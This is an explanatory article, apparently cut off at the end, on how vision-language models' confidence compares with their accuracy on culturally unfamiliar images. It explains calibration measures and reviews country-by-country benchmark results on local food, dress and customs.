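# How Model Confidence Behaves on Culturally Unfamiliar Images

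## What it means for confidence to fall with accuracy

Vision-language models (VLMs) are AI models that take images and text together. Some, such as OpenAI's CLIP, match pictures with written labels, while others, such as GPT, Gemini, Claude and Qwen-VL, answer questions about a picture in words. They learn from very large collections of captioned images, and they answer less accurately when a photograph is culturally unfamiliar, meaning that it shows a place, object or custom that was rare in those collections. The model's confidence may not fall along with its accuracy, in which case the user gets no warning that an answer is less reliable.

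Suppose a user shows a model a photograph of a couple in the wedding dress of Aceh, at the northern tip of Sumatra in Indonesia, and asks which region the clothes come from. The model wrongly answers "West Sumatra" and, when asked how sure it is, answers "90%". This example is invented, but real models have also struggled with culturally specific images and been overconfident in wrong answers. *Zero-Shot Captioning for Cultural Heritage* (2026) reproduces machine captions of an Acehnese wedding couple, one of which, "A man and a woman in traditional dress", is vague rather than wrong. *Benchmarking Vision Language Models for Cultural Understanding* (Awal, Nayak and colleagues, 2024) includes an outright error, in which GPT-4 misidentified a Naghali, a traditional Iranian storyteller, as a dervish. *Overconfidence is Key* (Groot and Valdenegro-Toro, 2024) reports that GPT-4V, OpenAI's image-reading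 model of 2023, counted one octopus in a photograph from Japan that showed five, and put its confidence at 100%.

Training collections cover the world unevenly. In *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) traced English captions of common things, such as houses and flags, to countries. They traced 48.0% of the samples to the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada, and 3.8% to all of Africa. A model trained on such data will make more mistakes on photographs from some countries than from others. If it answered "West Sumatra" with 30% confidence, the user would know to check.

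### Classifier, token and stated confidence

Researchers use the word "confidence" for three different numbers.

Classifier confidence is the highest probability a model gives to any of the labels it chooses among. With CLIP, a developer supplies the candidate labels, the model scores how well each one matches the image, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. These probabilities depend on which labels the developer includes. If an image shows Acehnese dress but the only labels are Javanese, Balinese and Minangkabau dress, the probabilities still add up to 1, and one of the wrong labels may have a probability close to 1.

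Token confidence is based on the probabilities that a text-generating model gives to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Dang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Instinct vs. Reflection*, measured it on multiple-choice questions about images. They had each model answer with a single option label. They then took the probabilities of all the labels at that position, rescaled them to add up to 1, and used the value for the chosen option. Token confidence is harder to measure for free-form answers because a developer has to combine the probabilities of several tokens, and a model may divide its probability between "Aceh" and "Acehnese dress" even though both are right.

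Stated confidence, which researchers usually call verbalized confidence, is the number or phrase a model writes when asked how sure it is. Dang and colleagues asked for a percentage for every option. The percentages need not add up to 100, so a model can give high percentages to two options or low ones to all of them. The researchers also found that stated and token confidence often disagreed for the same answer. A model could write a high percentage for an option whose label it had given a low probability.

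People using a chat application see only the model's stated confidence, and they normally have to ask for it. Developers can see more, though how much depends on the provider. Dang and colleagues describe token probabilities as readily accessible through standard programming interfaces for both open and closed models. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?*, point instead to closed models that return only text, which leaves stated confidence as the only direct signal. Whoever runs a classifier can see its confidence, but the public seldom can. A result about one of these measures is therefore weak evidence about the others. For example, CLIP's probabilities could drop sharply on images of Acehnese weddings while a chat model still states 90% confidence.

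*Uncertainty as Perceptual Testimony in Vision-Language Models* argues that comparing stated percentages with success rates is a category error. It likens a softmax probability to a measurement and a statement such as "I'm 95% sure" to a witness's testimony. Testimony, it argues, is better judged by whether the confidence rests on reasons and gives way to contrary evidence. That is a fair point about a single conversation. But whether the percentage is a measurement or testimony, a picture editor who handles hundreds of captions and prints those marked 90% needs to know how many of them will be wrong.

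### Calibration and the overconfidence gap

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are right. A less accurate model can be better calibrated than a more accurate one. For example, a model with 50% accuracy is calibrated if its confidence is always 50%, while a model with 90% accuracy is overconfident if its confidence is always 100%.

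The usual summary figure is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, commonly ten or fifteen of equal width. In each bin they take the distance between average confidence and accuracy, and then they average those distances, giving each bin a weight in proportion to the number of answers in it:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc_b − conf_b|

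Here N is the total number of answers, n_b is the number in bin b, and acc_b and conf_b are the accuracy and mean confidence in that bin.

The overconfidence gap is a simpler measure, equal to mean confidence minus accuracy over all answers, in percentage points. It needs no bins and can be positive or negative, with a positive gap meaning that the model is overconfident. Three imaginary models, each with 100 answers in two bins, show how the two measures relate.

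| Model | Higher-confidence bin | Lower-confidence bin | ECE | Overconfidence gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 answers at 90%, of which 75% right | 40 answers at 60%, of which 50% right | 13 | +13 |
| B | 60 answers at 90%, of which 75% right | 40 answers at 60%, of which 70% right | 13 | +5 |
| C | 60 answers at 75%, of which 90% right | 40 answers at 50%, of which 60% right | 13 | −13 |

Model A's ECE is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 10 = 13 points. Its mean confidence is 78% and its accuracy is 65%, so its overconfidence gap is also 13 points. Model B is overconfident in one bin and underconfident in the other, so its errors partly cancel in the gap but add up in the ECE. Model C is underconfident in both bins and has the same ECE as A.

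The size of the overconfidence gap can never exceed the ECE. The gap is the weighted sum of the signed differences, conf_b − acc_b, and the ECE is the weighted sum of their absolute values, so positive and negative differences cancel in the gap but not in the ECE. The two are equal in size when every bin errs in the same direction, as in A and C.

ECE also hides the direction of miscalibration in real results. Groot and Valdenegro-Toro tested language models on text tasks in December 2023. The models are now old, but the arithmetic still applies. GPT-4 had an ECE of 13.5 points when judging whether a sentence was positive or negative, and GPT-3.5 had a similar ECE of 12.7 points when finding names in text. But GPT-4 was underconfident, with 92.0% accuracy and 78.5% mean confidence, while GPT-3.5 was overconfident, with 82.7% accuracy and 95.5% mean confidence. To show the direction, the paper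 proposed a Net Calibration Error, which is the overconfidence gap with its sign reversed, so negative values mean overconfidence. It also warned against relying on this measure alone, because errors in different bins can cancel, as they did for GPT-3.5 on the sentence task, where the net error was only 0.15 but the ECE was 3.55.

A study of unfamiliar images that reports ECE alone therefore answers only part of the main question. Suppose ECE is 5 points on European photographs and 15 on African ones. The overconfidence gap may lie anywhere between −5 and +5 points on the European photographs and between −15 and +15 on the African ones. Calibration is worse on the African photographs, but the higher ECE could come from overconfidence or underconfidence.

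A further difficulty is that small samples tend to inflate ECE. CulturalVQA, the test set from Awal and colleagues, has 2,378 questions across 11 countries, or a little over 200 per country. If each country's answers are split evenly into ten bins, each bin holds about 20. For a perfectly calibrated model, the accuracy of 20 answers given at 80% confidence will differ from 80% by about 7 points on average, by chance alone. ECE uses the absolute size of these gaps, so they do not cancel across bins. Countries with fewer photographs will therefore tend to show a higher ECE, even if the model is equally well calibrated on them.

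The result also depends on how a study handles abstentions, where a model declines to answer or writes that it does not know. For factual questions, Xuan and colleagues computed ECE over attempted answers only. That is reasonable, but if a model declines most questions about Aceh, its score is based only on the few it attempted.

### The tracking gap

To find out whether confidence falls with accuracy, one has to compare two sets of images. Suppose a model answers questions about familiar images with 85% accuracy and 92% mean confidence, and questions about unfamiliar ones with 55% accuracy and 88% mean confidence. Its accuracy has dropped by 30 points and its confidence by 4. The overconfidence gap has grown from 7 points to 33. The difference between those two gaps, +26 points, is the tracking gap:

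tracking gap = change in confidence − change in accuracy = (−4) − (−30) = +26

The measure comes from *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (Du, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), which used it to compare languages rather than images. It is zero when confidence falls exactly as much as accuracy, positive when confidence falls less, and negative when confidence falls more.

| Case | Familiar images: accuracy / confidence | Unfamiliar images: accuracy / confidence | Overconfidence gap | Tracking gap |
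|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence hardly falls | 85 / 92 | 55 / 88 | +7, then +33 | +26 |
| Confidence does not fall at all | 85 / 92 | 55 / 92 | +7, then +37 | +30 |
| Full tracking | 85 / 92 | 55 / 62 | +7 both times | 0 |
| Equally overconfident on both sets | 70 / 95 | 40 / 65 | +25 both times | 0 |

When confidence doesn't change, the tracking gap equals the loss of accuracy, so a large gap requires a large loss. The model in the first row has a gap of +26 because its accuracy fell 30 points and its confidence fell only 4, or 13% of the drop it should have shown. A model that loses 3 points of accuracy and no confidence has a gap of only 3, even though its confidence didn't respond at all. The gap is therefore best read alongside the changes in accuracy and confidence.

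The model in the last row is as overconfident on familiar images as on unfamiliar ones, so unfamiliarity does not cause its overconfidence. Its confidence scores mislead users in Ohio as well as in Aceh. A researcher who tested only unfamiliar images would see 65% confidence and 40% accuracy, and might blame the 25-point gap on cultural unfamiliarity.

The evidence often stops at this point, as it does with WorldVQA, a test from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *WorldVQA* (Zhou, Shao and colleagues, 2026) asked models to give the exact name of things in pictures, from well-known logos to rare craft objects. The best model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, got 47.4% right. According to The Decoder's *Best multimodal models still can't crack 50 percent*, the same model stated a confidence of 95% or more in over 85% of cases, whether it was right or wrong. Even if its confidence in all the remaining cases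 had been zero, its mean confidence would have been about 81%, which puts the overconfidence gap above 30 points. However, the test leaves out every question that all five trial models could answer and includes only some of the other easy ones. The result therefore documents heavy overconfidence on hard naming questions, but it doesn't show how much would remain on easy and familiar pictures. Without a familiar comparison set, the tracking gap can't be computed.

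Du and colleagues tested 25 text-only models that choose among fixed options, using the same questions in English and 13 other languages. Outside English, accuracy fell by 3.5 points on average and confidence by 1.8, about half as much. In English, the models' confidence exceeded their accuracy by only 0.4 points, which rules out the explanation that they were already overconfident. Photographs don't allow such a clean comparison, because a picture can't be translated from one culture to another as a question can be translated between languages. A picture of an English wedding and one of an Acehnese wedding also differ in lighting, clutter and the difficulty of the question the annotator wrote, and each of these can affect accuracy, confidence or both.

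### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Even with a tracking gap of zero, a model's confidence may not be very useful. The full-tracking model, for example, has 55% accuracy and 62% mean confidence on unfamiliar images. If it gives 62% to every answer, a user learns that captions of Indonesian wedding photographs are risky in general, but not which ones to distrust. If it instead gives 90% to every right answer and about 28% to every wrong one, the mean is still 62%, but the user can easily identify and discard the errors.

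This ability to separate right answers from wrong ones is called error ranking. Researchers often measure it by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A score of 50% is chance, and 100% is perfect separation. The model that gives every answer 62% confidence scores 50%, and the one that gives right answers 90% and wrong answers 28% scores 100%.

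Good calibration and poor ranking can occur together. In Dang and colleagues' tables, MiniCPM-V-2.6, a small open model, has an ECE of only 3.31 points on a general image test but an AUROC of 59.48. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports an extreme case of poor ranking, in which a version of Qwen-VL gave practically the same token confidence, 0.999, to every answer, so its confidence could not flag any of its errors. Moonshot AI's *Introducing WorldVQA* uses a related measure, the slope of accuracy against stated confidence, which is ideally 1.

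The level of confidence is also much easier to correct than the ranking. In one step, Dang and colleagues add the same constant to the log-odds of every answer (the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) until mean confidence equals accuracy. This closes the overconfidence gap on those answers without changing their order. Simple corrections such as temperature scaling, which softens or sharpens all of a model's probabilities by one factor, also mainly correct the level. In Du and colleagues' language tests, both the level and the ranking were worse outside English. AUROC, which measures the ranking, fell from 88.9 in English to an average of 86.7 in other languages.

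AUROC needs careful interpretation when a test mixes familiar and unfamiliar images. Suppose a model gives 92% confidence to every familiar image and 62% to every unfamiliar one, with the accuracies from the full-tracking example and equally many images of each kind. Its AUROC is 50 within each group but about 68 for the two combined, because the model gives lower confidence to the harder group. That has some value, but it doesn't help a user whose photographs all come from Aceh.

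### Country and income as stand-ins

Companies do not publish the images they train their commercial models on, so nobody has a direct measure of how unfamiliar a photograph is to one of these models, and researchers use substitutes. *CultureMINE* (2026), a survey of work on culture in language technology, found that 72.8% of papers used language as their main substitute for culture and 22.2% used country or region. Tests with photographs rely on country and sometimes on household income. A geodiverse benchmark is a test set that covers many countries or income levels so that researchers can compare results between them.

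Countries are not culturally uniform. In *Common to Whom?*, Madhusudan, More and colleagues (2026) asked people in five regions of India 611 text-only questions about everyday customs. They counted a region as having an answer when at least four of its five participants agreed. All five regions had an answer to 132 of the questions, but they shared the same answer on only 52 of those (39.4%). Festivals and rituals had the least agreement of any topic, which is directly relevant to wedding photographs. *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (2025) argues more broadly that states are political constructions whose borders cut across ethnic, linguistic and religious groups, and cites a benchmark that puts Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under a single label.

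Awal and colleagues use country as a stand-in for culture and acknowledge the limitations of doing so. For a human baseline, they scored local annotators' answers against one another. Scores were lowest in Rwanda (56.05%) and Nigeria (61.76%), which they attribute partly to cultural variety within those countries. Where local people disagree about the right answer, a model loses marks for reasons that have little to do with its training images. GPT-4's accuracy correlated with the annotators' accuracy across countries (0.75), so some of the difference between countries may come from the questions.

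Income is also an imperfect proxy for unfamiliarity. Dollar Street, the best-known image set with income data, shows household objects such as stoves and toothbrushes in homes around the world. Awal and colleagues class it as a test of recognition rather than of cultural understanding. A stove in a poor home may be hard to recognise because it is an open fire, because the room is dark, or because few people have put pictures of such kitchens online. Only the last of these is unfamiliarity in the sense used here. With ceremonial dress, higher income may even go with less familiar images, since the richest family in town can own the most elaborate local costume.

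An imperfect proxy for unfamiliarity can shrink or widen the tracking gap, depending on how it fails. If half the pictures from the "unfamiliar" country show familiar things, such as a football match or a bottle of cola, and the model responds to them as it does to any familiar image, the 26-point gap in the worked example shrinks to 13. Such mixing hides part of a real gap without creating a false one. The effects of poor lighting, ambiguous questions and disputed answers are less predictable. A dark photograph may lower both accuracy and confidence. A disputed answer key lowers accuracy but has no bearing on how confident the model should be, so the result looks exactly like confidence failing to fall with accuracy.

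## Questions about local culture: how far accuracy falls and which mistakes recur

In studying the tracking gap, researchers have measured accuracy much more often than confidence. They usually test models on pictures from many countries, with questions that local people helped to write. Two datasets from 2024 established this method. CulturalVQA, by Nayak, Jain, Awal and colleagues, covers 11 countries. CVQA, by David Romero and colleagues, is larger, with 10,000 questions from 30 countries in 31 languages, according to *MMA-ASIA* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025).

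Average scores on these tests have risen quickly. In *Vision Language Models are Confused Tourists* (2025), Irawan, Hanif and colleagues found that GPT-5 answered 74.7% of CVQA questions correctly without being told which country each picture came from. The best result they cite from the original CVQA paper is 48.7%, by InstructBLIP, a much older open model. On WorldCuisines, a test about food, GPT-5 chose the right dish 92.7% of the time and the right country 78.4% of the time, compared with 88.4% and 66.5% for GPT-4o. But these scores are averages over all countries, and a model's average can rise while its scores stay far lower for the countries it does worst on. The country-by-country results below come from models of 2024 and 2025, and the best models of late 2026 would probably score higher.

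### Accuracy by country

*BLEnD-Vis* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on everyday customs in 16 regions, including snacks, sports and holidays. It turned each fact into three multiple-choice questions with four options each. For example, the first question might be what preschool children in West Java commonly eat as a snack, and the right answer is jelly. The second names jelly, and the model has to pick the region. The third is the same as the second, but with a picture of the snack instead of its name. Guessing would give 25% accuracy on all three.

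| Region | Text: name the thing | Text: name the region | Picture: name the region |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 64.9 | 77.4 | 80.9 |
| China | 61.9 | 67.8 | 82.2 |
| South Korea | 58.6 | 67.0 | 78.2 |
| Indonesia | 52.8 | 59.0 | 73.5 |
| West Java | 44.2 | 44.3 | 59.3 |
| Assam | 46.6 | 38.0 | 57.1 |
| North Korea | 49.5 | 35.5 | 55.5 |
| Algeria | 50.7 | 36.8 | 53.3 |

*Mean accuracy of 12 models, in percent, for eight of the 16 regions.*

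On the picture questions, average accuracy across models ranges from 82.2% for China to 53.3% for Algeria, a gap of 29 points. The gap is nearly as large even for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, one of the better open models in the test, which scored 95.3% on China and 67.4% on Algeria.

Some countries outside the West score higher than Western ones. China comes first, ahead of the United Kingdom and the United States, and South Korea and Mexico come ahead of Spain and Greece. Some of the largest differences are between closely related places. North Korea scores 23 points below South Korea, and West Java scores 14 points below Indonesia, the country it belongs to. One possible reason is that models pick the better-known member of such a pair when both are among the options, but the published tables don't show which wrong option the models chose.

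An image generator made the pictures in this test from prompts that named the region, so they may contain stereotyped local details that make the region easier to guess. Tan and colleagues checked this by collecting real photographs for 100 of the facts. Three models averaged 76.3% on the photographs and 74.7% on the generated pictures, so the overall level of accuracy seems realistic. However, 100 facts over 16 regions is only about six per region, too few to show whether the differences between regions would be the same with photographs.

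Kim, Park and colleagues (2025), in *World in a Frame*, showed ten models pictures of 247 dishes from 30 countries, each on a plain white background, and asked them to name the dish and its country. The models had no options to choose from, so a lucky guess was unlikely. GPT-5 named the right country for 48.7% of the pictures and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for 45.7%, while the average of all ten models was 26.1%. Accuracy was particularly high for India, Korea, Japan, China, Italy, Poland and the United States, a group that again includes both Western and non-Western countries. The paper shows the results by country only as a heatmap, so it gives no exact spread.

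Errors in the answer key explain some of the low scores. The dataset's four dishes for Sudan include vanilla cake, a cucumber salad with yogurt, and khachapuri, a cheese bread from Georgia. Its German dishes include edikang ikong, a Nigerian vegetable soup. A model that answers "Georgia" for khachapuri or "Nigeria" for edikang ikong loses a mark, although it has good reason to be confident. The models did far better on a second set, made up of 219 dishes cropped from real photographs, averaging 69.4%, with GPT-5 at 87.7%. That set covers only 10 countries and has different dishes, so the improvement could come from better-known food, a cleaner answer key or the photographs themselves.

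### When the questions differ by country

The MMA-ASIA test shows how much a country's score depends on who writes its questions. Teams in eight Asian countries each collected pictures and wrote 500 questions about them, most of which require several steps of reasoning. In one Chinese question, the model must name the master of a mythological figure shown in a picture. To do so, it has to detect the celestial dog in a corner, identify the figure as Erlang Shen, and then recall who taught him.

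China ranked first on the picture questions in BLEnD-Vis, but it ranks last here when GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash or Claude Sonnet 4 answers in English. The Chinese team probably wrote harder questions, so the low ranking is weak evidence that these models are less familiar with Chinese culture than with Mongolian culture.

Zheng and colleagues also rewrote every picture question as a text question that states what the picture shows and has the same options. Comparing the two versions keeps the difficulty of the question roughly constant. The table gives GPT-4o's results in English.

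| Country | With the picture | In text only | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 38.4 | 46.2 | −7.8 |
| India | 45.6 | 59.6 | −14.0 |
| Indonesia | 50.2 | 55.2 | −5.0 |
| Mongolia | 53.0 | 59.8 | −6.8 |
| Japan | 60.0 | 66.4 | −6.4 |
| Vietnam | 63.8 | 72.8 | −9.0 |
| South Korea | 65.8 | 75.2 | −9.4 |
| Singapore | 70.6 | 68.2 | +2.4 |

*GPT-4o's accuracy in percent, with the difference in points.*

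The picture scores differ by 32 points between China and Singapore, and the text scores differ by 29 points between China and South Korea. GPT-4o scores at most 14 points lower when it has to read the answer off a picture, and for Singapore it scores no lower. Most of the spread between countries therefore comes from the questions and from what the model knows about their subjects, and less of it from failing to recognise what is in the picture. This seriously complicates a study of confidence, because a model could recognise a Chinese statue, be rightly sure of that, and still get a hard question about it wrong.

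Accuracy also depends on the language of the question. On the same Indian pictures, GPT-4o scored 65.8% in Hindi and 45.6% in English. For Mongolia, it scored higher in English (53.0%) than in Mongolian (41.4%). How familiar a picture is to a model therefore varies with the language, which affects how much of its knowledge the model can use.

Accuracy can also overstate what a model knows. Zheng and colleagues asked the models to explain their choices, and had another model check the explanations against the facts needed for each answer. For the commercial models, between 5% and 20% of the right answers came with an explanation that contradicted those facts or left them out. The models probably reached some of these answers by guessing or by ruling out the other options.

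### Well-known countries as the default answer

A model that keeps naming the same well-known country in place of a lesser-known one may be mistaking one culture for another, and could easily do so with high confidence. Errors scattered over many countries may instead mean that the model is guessing.

BLEnD-Vis tests the same facts with two forms of text question. When models must name the region instead of the thing, accuracy rises by 12.5 points for the United States and falls by 14 points for North Korea. This pattern would appear if models answered with a well-known region whenever they were unsure. Suppose a model knows half the answers for both the United States and Assam, and picks the United States whenever it doesn't know. If the United States is always an option, the model will score 100% on the American questions and 50% on the Assamese ones. Part of its American score would then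 come from the same habit that causes its errors on Assam. Tan and colleagues also suggest this explanation, though naming a region from a common thing such as running may be harder for other reasons too.

Kim and colleagues found that, for the dishes on white backgrounds, models often assigned African and Asian food to India or China, and European and North American food to the United States. Most mistakes for Asian and European dishes named a country on the right continent, so many were near misses. Calling a Nepali dish Indian is a different kind of error from calling a Kenyan dish Chinese, but it's hard to say how common each kind is without numbers for individual pairs of countries.

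For *Vision Language Models are Confused Tourists*, Irawan and colleagues collected pictures of 243 dishes, garments and musical instruments from 57 countries and added a flag, a landmark or both from another country to each picture. In one version, they pasted small images into the corners. In another, they used an image generator to build the flag or landmark into the scene. They then asked 11 models, some in several settings, to name the item and its country of origin.

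The researchers separated wrong answers that named the added country from those that named another country. In the second group, GPT-5 answered India in 9.1% of cases, China in 6.7% and Japan in 3.0%. If its errors were spread evenly over the 56 wrong countries, each would get 1.8%. India and China were also among the three most common wrong answers for every other model. The preference is real, but the three countries together make up less than a fifth of GPT-5's wrong answers in this group. Some of those are again near misses, because the test includes items from India's neighbors Pakistan, Nepal and Bangladesh.

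### Flags, landmarks and backgrounds

The added flags and landmarks show that a familiar clue can also replace knowledge of the object. A pasted flag, at most a fifth of the picture's width and height, lowered accuracy by up to 18.4%, and a pasted landmark by up to 6.9%. Versions made with the image generator lowered accuracy by an average of 17.3%, compared with 8.4% for pasted images. Models that were worse at naming countries were also more likely to name the added country when they were wrong, with a correlation of −0.76 between accuracy and the share of such errors across models and regions of the world. GPT-5 lost the most accuracy in several parts of Africa, Latin America and the Middle East, while its results for Southeast Asia were fairly stable.

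The models' reliance on flags is partly defensible, because a flag beside a dish on a menu or a costume in a museum usually does show where the item comes from. But the question was about the garment's country of origin, and a person who recognised the garment would ignore the flag.

Backgrounds have a similar effect, even without a flag. When Kim and colleagues placed their dishes in front of streets and landmarks from around the world, GPT-5's accuracy in naming the country fell from 48.7% to 25.0%. Across all models and types of added material, including a second dish, 15% of answers switched to the country of the added material and another 12% switched to a different country on the same continent. Ordinary streets were about as misleading as landmarks. Neutral objects such as scissors and a teddy bear generally did no more harm than the cultural distractors, and often less, so clutter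 alone doesn't explain the result.

A misleading background may make a model more certain as well as less accurate. A model that doesn't recognise Acehnese wedding dress might answer hesitantly when the photo shows it against a plain wall, but firmly when the Eiffel Tower is in the background. Neither study measured whether this happens.

### Do models repeat their mistakes?

Tan and colleagues also checked whether models gave the same wrong answer to a picture question and to a text question that names the item and asks for its region. The models chose the same wrong region in both forms 8.13% of the time for North Korean items, compared with 6.87% for Assam and 2.00% for the United States. They interpret this as a sign of entrenched bias, in which unsure models choose the same well-known region both times.

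But the models also got far more North Korean questions wrong, which would raise the rate even if the errors were random. The paper's detailed results make it possible to separate the two explanations.

| Region | Picture question wrong | Wrong in both forms | Same wrong answer in both | As a share of picture errors | As a share of double errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 19.1 | 8.0 | 2.0 | 10% | 25% |
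| China | 17.8 | 9.5 | 2.4 | 14% | 25% |
| Algeria | 46.7 | 35.3 | 6.6 | 14% | 19% |
| Assam | 42.9 | 33.0 | 6.9 | 16% | 21% |
| North Korea | 44.5 | 34.1 | 8.1 | 18% | 24% |

*The first three columns of numbers are percentages of all questions about the region.*

Repeated errors make up 18% of all picture errors for North Korea and 10% for the United States, a much smaller relative difference than the one between 8.13% and 2.00%. The difference disappears in the last column, which counts only the questions that a model got wrong in both forms, because only those can have a repeated error. On these questions, models gave the same wrong answer 24% of the time for North Korea and 25% of the time for the United States.

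Both figures are also lower than chance. Each question has three wrong options, so a model that picked among them at random would repeat its earlier error 33% of the time. The actual share is lower in all 16 regions, ranging from 18% in Azerbaijan and Ethiopia to 27% in the United Kingdom. Apparently, models often switch from one wrong region to another when given a picture. They may still favour well-known regions within each form, but the repeated errors in BLEnD-Vis are not good evidence of this.

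Some of the repeated errors may be reasonable. The paper's example is a question about where skiing is the most popular winter sport. The answer key lists the United Kingdom, but the model chose the United States both times.

A developer might trust an answer when the picture and text forms of a question agree. In the same data, that agreement is a much less reliable sign of a right answer for North Korea, the unfamiliar region, than for the United States. The two forms agree less often where accuracy is lower, on 33% of the North Korean questions compared with 68% of the American ones. When they do agree, the shared answer is wrong in 24% of the North Korean cases and 3% of the American ones.

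### Repetition and confidence

Repeating a mistake is a less reliable sign of confidence for a model than for a person. People tend to stick to answers they are sure of and change the ones they guessed.

Suppose two models are given an image of a dish from West Java, with Indonesia, West Java, Iran and Mexico as the options. The first gives Indonesia a token confidence of 94%. The second gives Indonesia 31%, West Java 29%, and Iran and Mexico 20% each. If both models always choose the most probable option, both will answer "Indonesia" every time, although the second gives West Java almost the same confidence. Researchers often run models this way because it makes results reproducible, and both Irawan and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues did so.

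Repeating a question is more informative when a model samples its answers according to its probabilities. Two samples would then match about 88% of the time for the first model and 26% for the second. This would show only how stable the answer is for one wording and one picture. A model can also be highly confident in one answer when it reads a question and equally confident in a different one when it sees the picture, so inconsistent answers do not always indicate low confidence.

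The dish experiment suggests that models often repeat the same mistake. Kim and colleagues used four versions of every dish on a white background, the original and three altered copies. They measured how much a model's answers varied using entropy, which is zero when every answer names the same country. For four answers, the next lowest value, when one answer differs from the other three, is 0.56 with natural logarithms or 0.81 with base-2 logarithms. The ten models averaged 0.20. If the measure was taken over the four versions, as the number of images suggests, models named the same country all four times for at least 65% of the dishes. Since they were right only 26% of the time, they must have given the same wrong country all four times for at least 38% of the dishes.

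Even a model with very low confidence could have repeated its errors this often, because the four versions of each picture are nearly the same. Answers became much less stable when the surroundings changed. With 50 different backgrounds per dish, entropy averaged 2.19, equivalent to splitting answers evenly among at least four countries. The researchers call entropy a proxy for confidence and found that distractors generally had less effect on dishes with low entropy on a white background. But some dishes that got very consistent answers on a white background got different ones in mixed scenes.

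Gemini's written reasoning in the flag experiment gives a more direct view of its confidence. Irawan and colleagues read samples of reasoning that led to wrong answers and often found doubt partway through, such as "Am I correct? I am not sure". In another sample, Gemini identified an added Romanian flag and a building in Bucharest behind an embroidered blouse, and concluded "Definitely Romania". The two cases would call for very different levels of trust, but the researchers asked only for a name and a country, so the final answers don't show this difference. They also chose the samples from wrong answers and did not count how often doubt appeared, so the samples don't show whether Gemini expressed less doubt when it was right. To find that out, researchers have to ask for a confidence figure with every answer, as some have done with Japanese and Vietnamese material.

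## Wedding and household photographs scored by country and income

An image classifier gives a probability with every label, so researchers can study its confidence directly. *No Classification without Representation* (Shankar, Halpern and colleagues, 2017) compared these probabilities for wedding photographs from different countries.

The Google team first examined where the images in two large public training sets came from. They identified the country of origin for about 2 million of the 9 million images in Open Images. More than 32% of these came from the United States, and 60% came from six countries in North America and Europe. In ImageNet, the older set, about 45% of images came from the United States. China and India have more than a third of the world's population, but China supplied about 1% of each set and India about 2%.

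Newer collections also cover countries unevenly. Basu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between a country's GDP and how often English captions place a picture there. South America accounts for 1.8% of the English captions but 26.4% of the Spanish ones, so a model trained mainly on English captions misses many pictures that exist online.

Shankar and colleagues then tested two classifiers of the same design, one trained on each set. They asked raters in Hyderabad, India, to search the web for pictures that matched a given label and showed a community the raters belonged to. For the label "groom, bridegroom", the results appeared to show Indian weddings. Both classifiers gave the right label a much lower probability on these pictures than on the standard test images. The ImageNet classifier often predicted "chain mail" instead, and sometimes "cloth", "academic gown" or "vestment".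 In every case the researchers examined, the classifier relied most on the person's face, although embroidered clothing would seem to explain such errors.

To cover more countries, the team collected web photographs with location data. They arranged pictures of bridegrooms by the log-likelihood that the Open Images classifier gave to "bridegroom". This is the logarithm of the probability, so zero means certainty and lower values mean lower probability. The American photographs cluster at the high end, while those from Ethiopia and Pakistan spread much more evenly along the scale. The real difference may be larger, because the team found the photographs with another image classifier, and any wedding it failed to recognise was left out of the test.

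### The right label and the chosen label

The plot shows the probability of the correct label, while classifier confidence is the probability of the label the classifier chooses. The two can differ whenever the classifier is wrong, so this result does not show that confidence falls on unfamiliar weddings. The table gives an invented example with three labels.

| | Familiar wedding | Unfamiliar wedding, one strong rival | Unfamiliar wedding, two equal rivals |
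|---|---|---|---|
| Bridegroom (correct) | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Chain mail | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.475 |
| Academic gown | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.475 |
| Log-likelihood of "bridegroom" | −0.11 | −3.00 | −3.00 |
| Classifier confidence | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.475 |

When a single incorrect label gets most of the probability, the classifier's answer changes from right to wrong but its confidence stays at 0.90, whereas its confidence falls by almost half when two incorrect labels are equally likely. A plot of the log-likelihood of "bridegroom" would not show this difference, because the value is the same for both unfamiliar weddings.

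This is possible because softmax makes the probabilities over a fixed list of labels add up to 1. It computes the probability of label i from the raw scores z of all the labels:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ exp(z_j)

Any probability that "bridegroom" loses therefore goes to other labels. If there are only three labels and the correct one has 0.05, another must have at least 0.475. ImageNet classifiers usually choose among 1,000 labels, so the remaining 0.95 can be spread much more thinly, and the classifier's confidence could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.95.

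Softmax probabilities also depend only on the differences between scores, not on their overall level. Raw scores of 5, 2 and 2 give probabilities of about 0.91, 0.05 and 0.05, and so do scores of 1, −2 and −2. A photograph that matches every label poorly can therefore produce the same confidence as one that matches its label well.

The classifier must have been confident about the American photographs at the high end of the wedding plot, because its highest probability for an image can't be lower than the probability it gave the correct label. Its confidence about the Ethiopian and Pakistani photographs at the low end could have been high or low.

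The plot also comes from the Open Images classifier, whereas the chain-mail errors come from the ImageNet one. ImageNet has one label per picture, which suits softmax, where the probabilities add up to 1. Open Images allows several labels per picture, so classifiers normally score each label separately, without that constraint. A low score for "bridegroom" could therefore occur with a high and correct score for "person", a high score for something that isn't in the picture, or low scores for everything. Both classifiers score every label, so the researchers could have plotted each picture's highest score without collecting more photographs.

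### CLIP scores and household income

Dollar Street contains 38,479 photographs from households in 63 countries and lists each household's monthly income, adjusted for local prices. Nwatu, Ignat and Mihalcea (2023) used it to test CLIP in *Bridging the Digital Divide*. They scored how well the model matched each photograph with a sentence naming its topic, such as "This is a photo of a toilet". Scores tended to rise with income, with a moderate rank correlation of 0.35.

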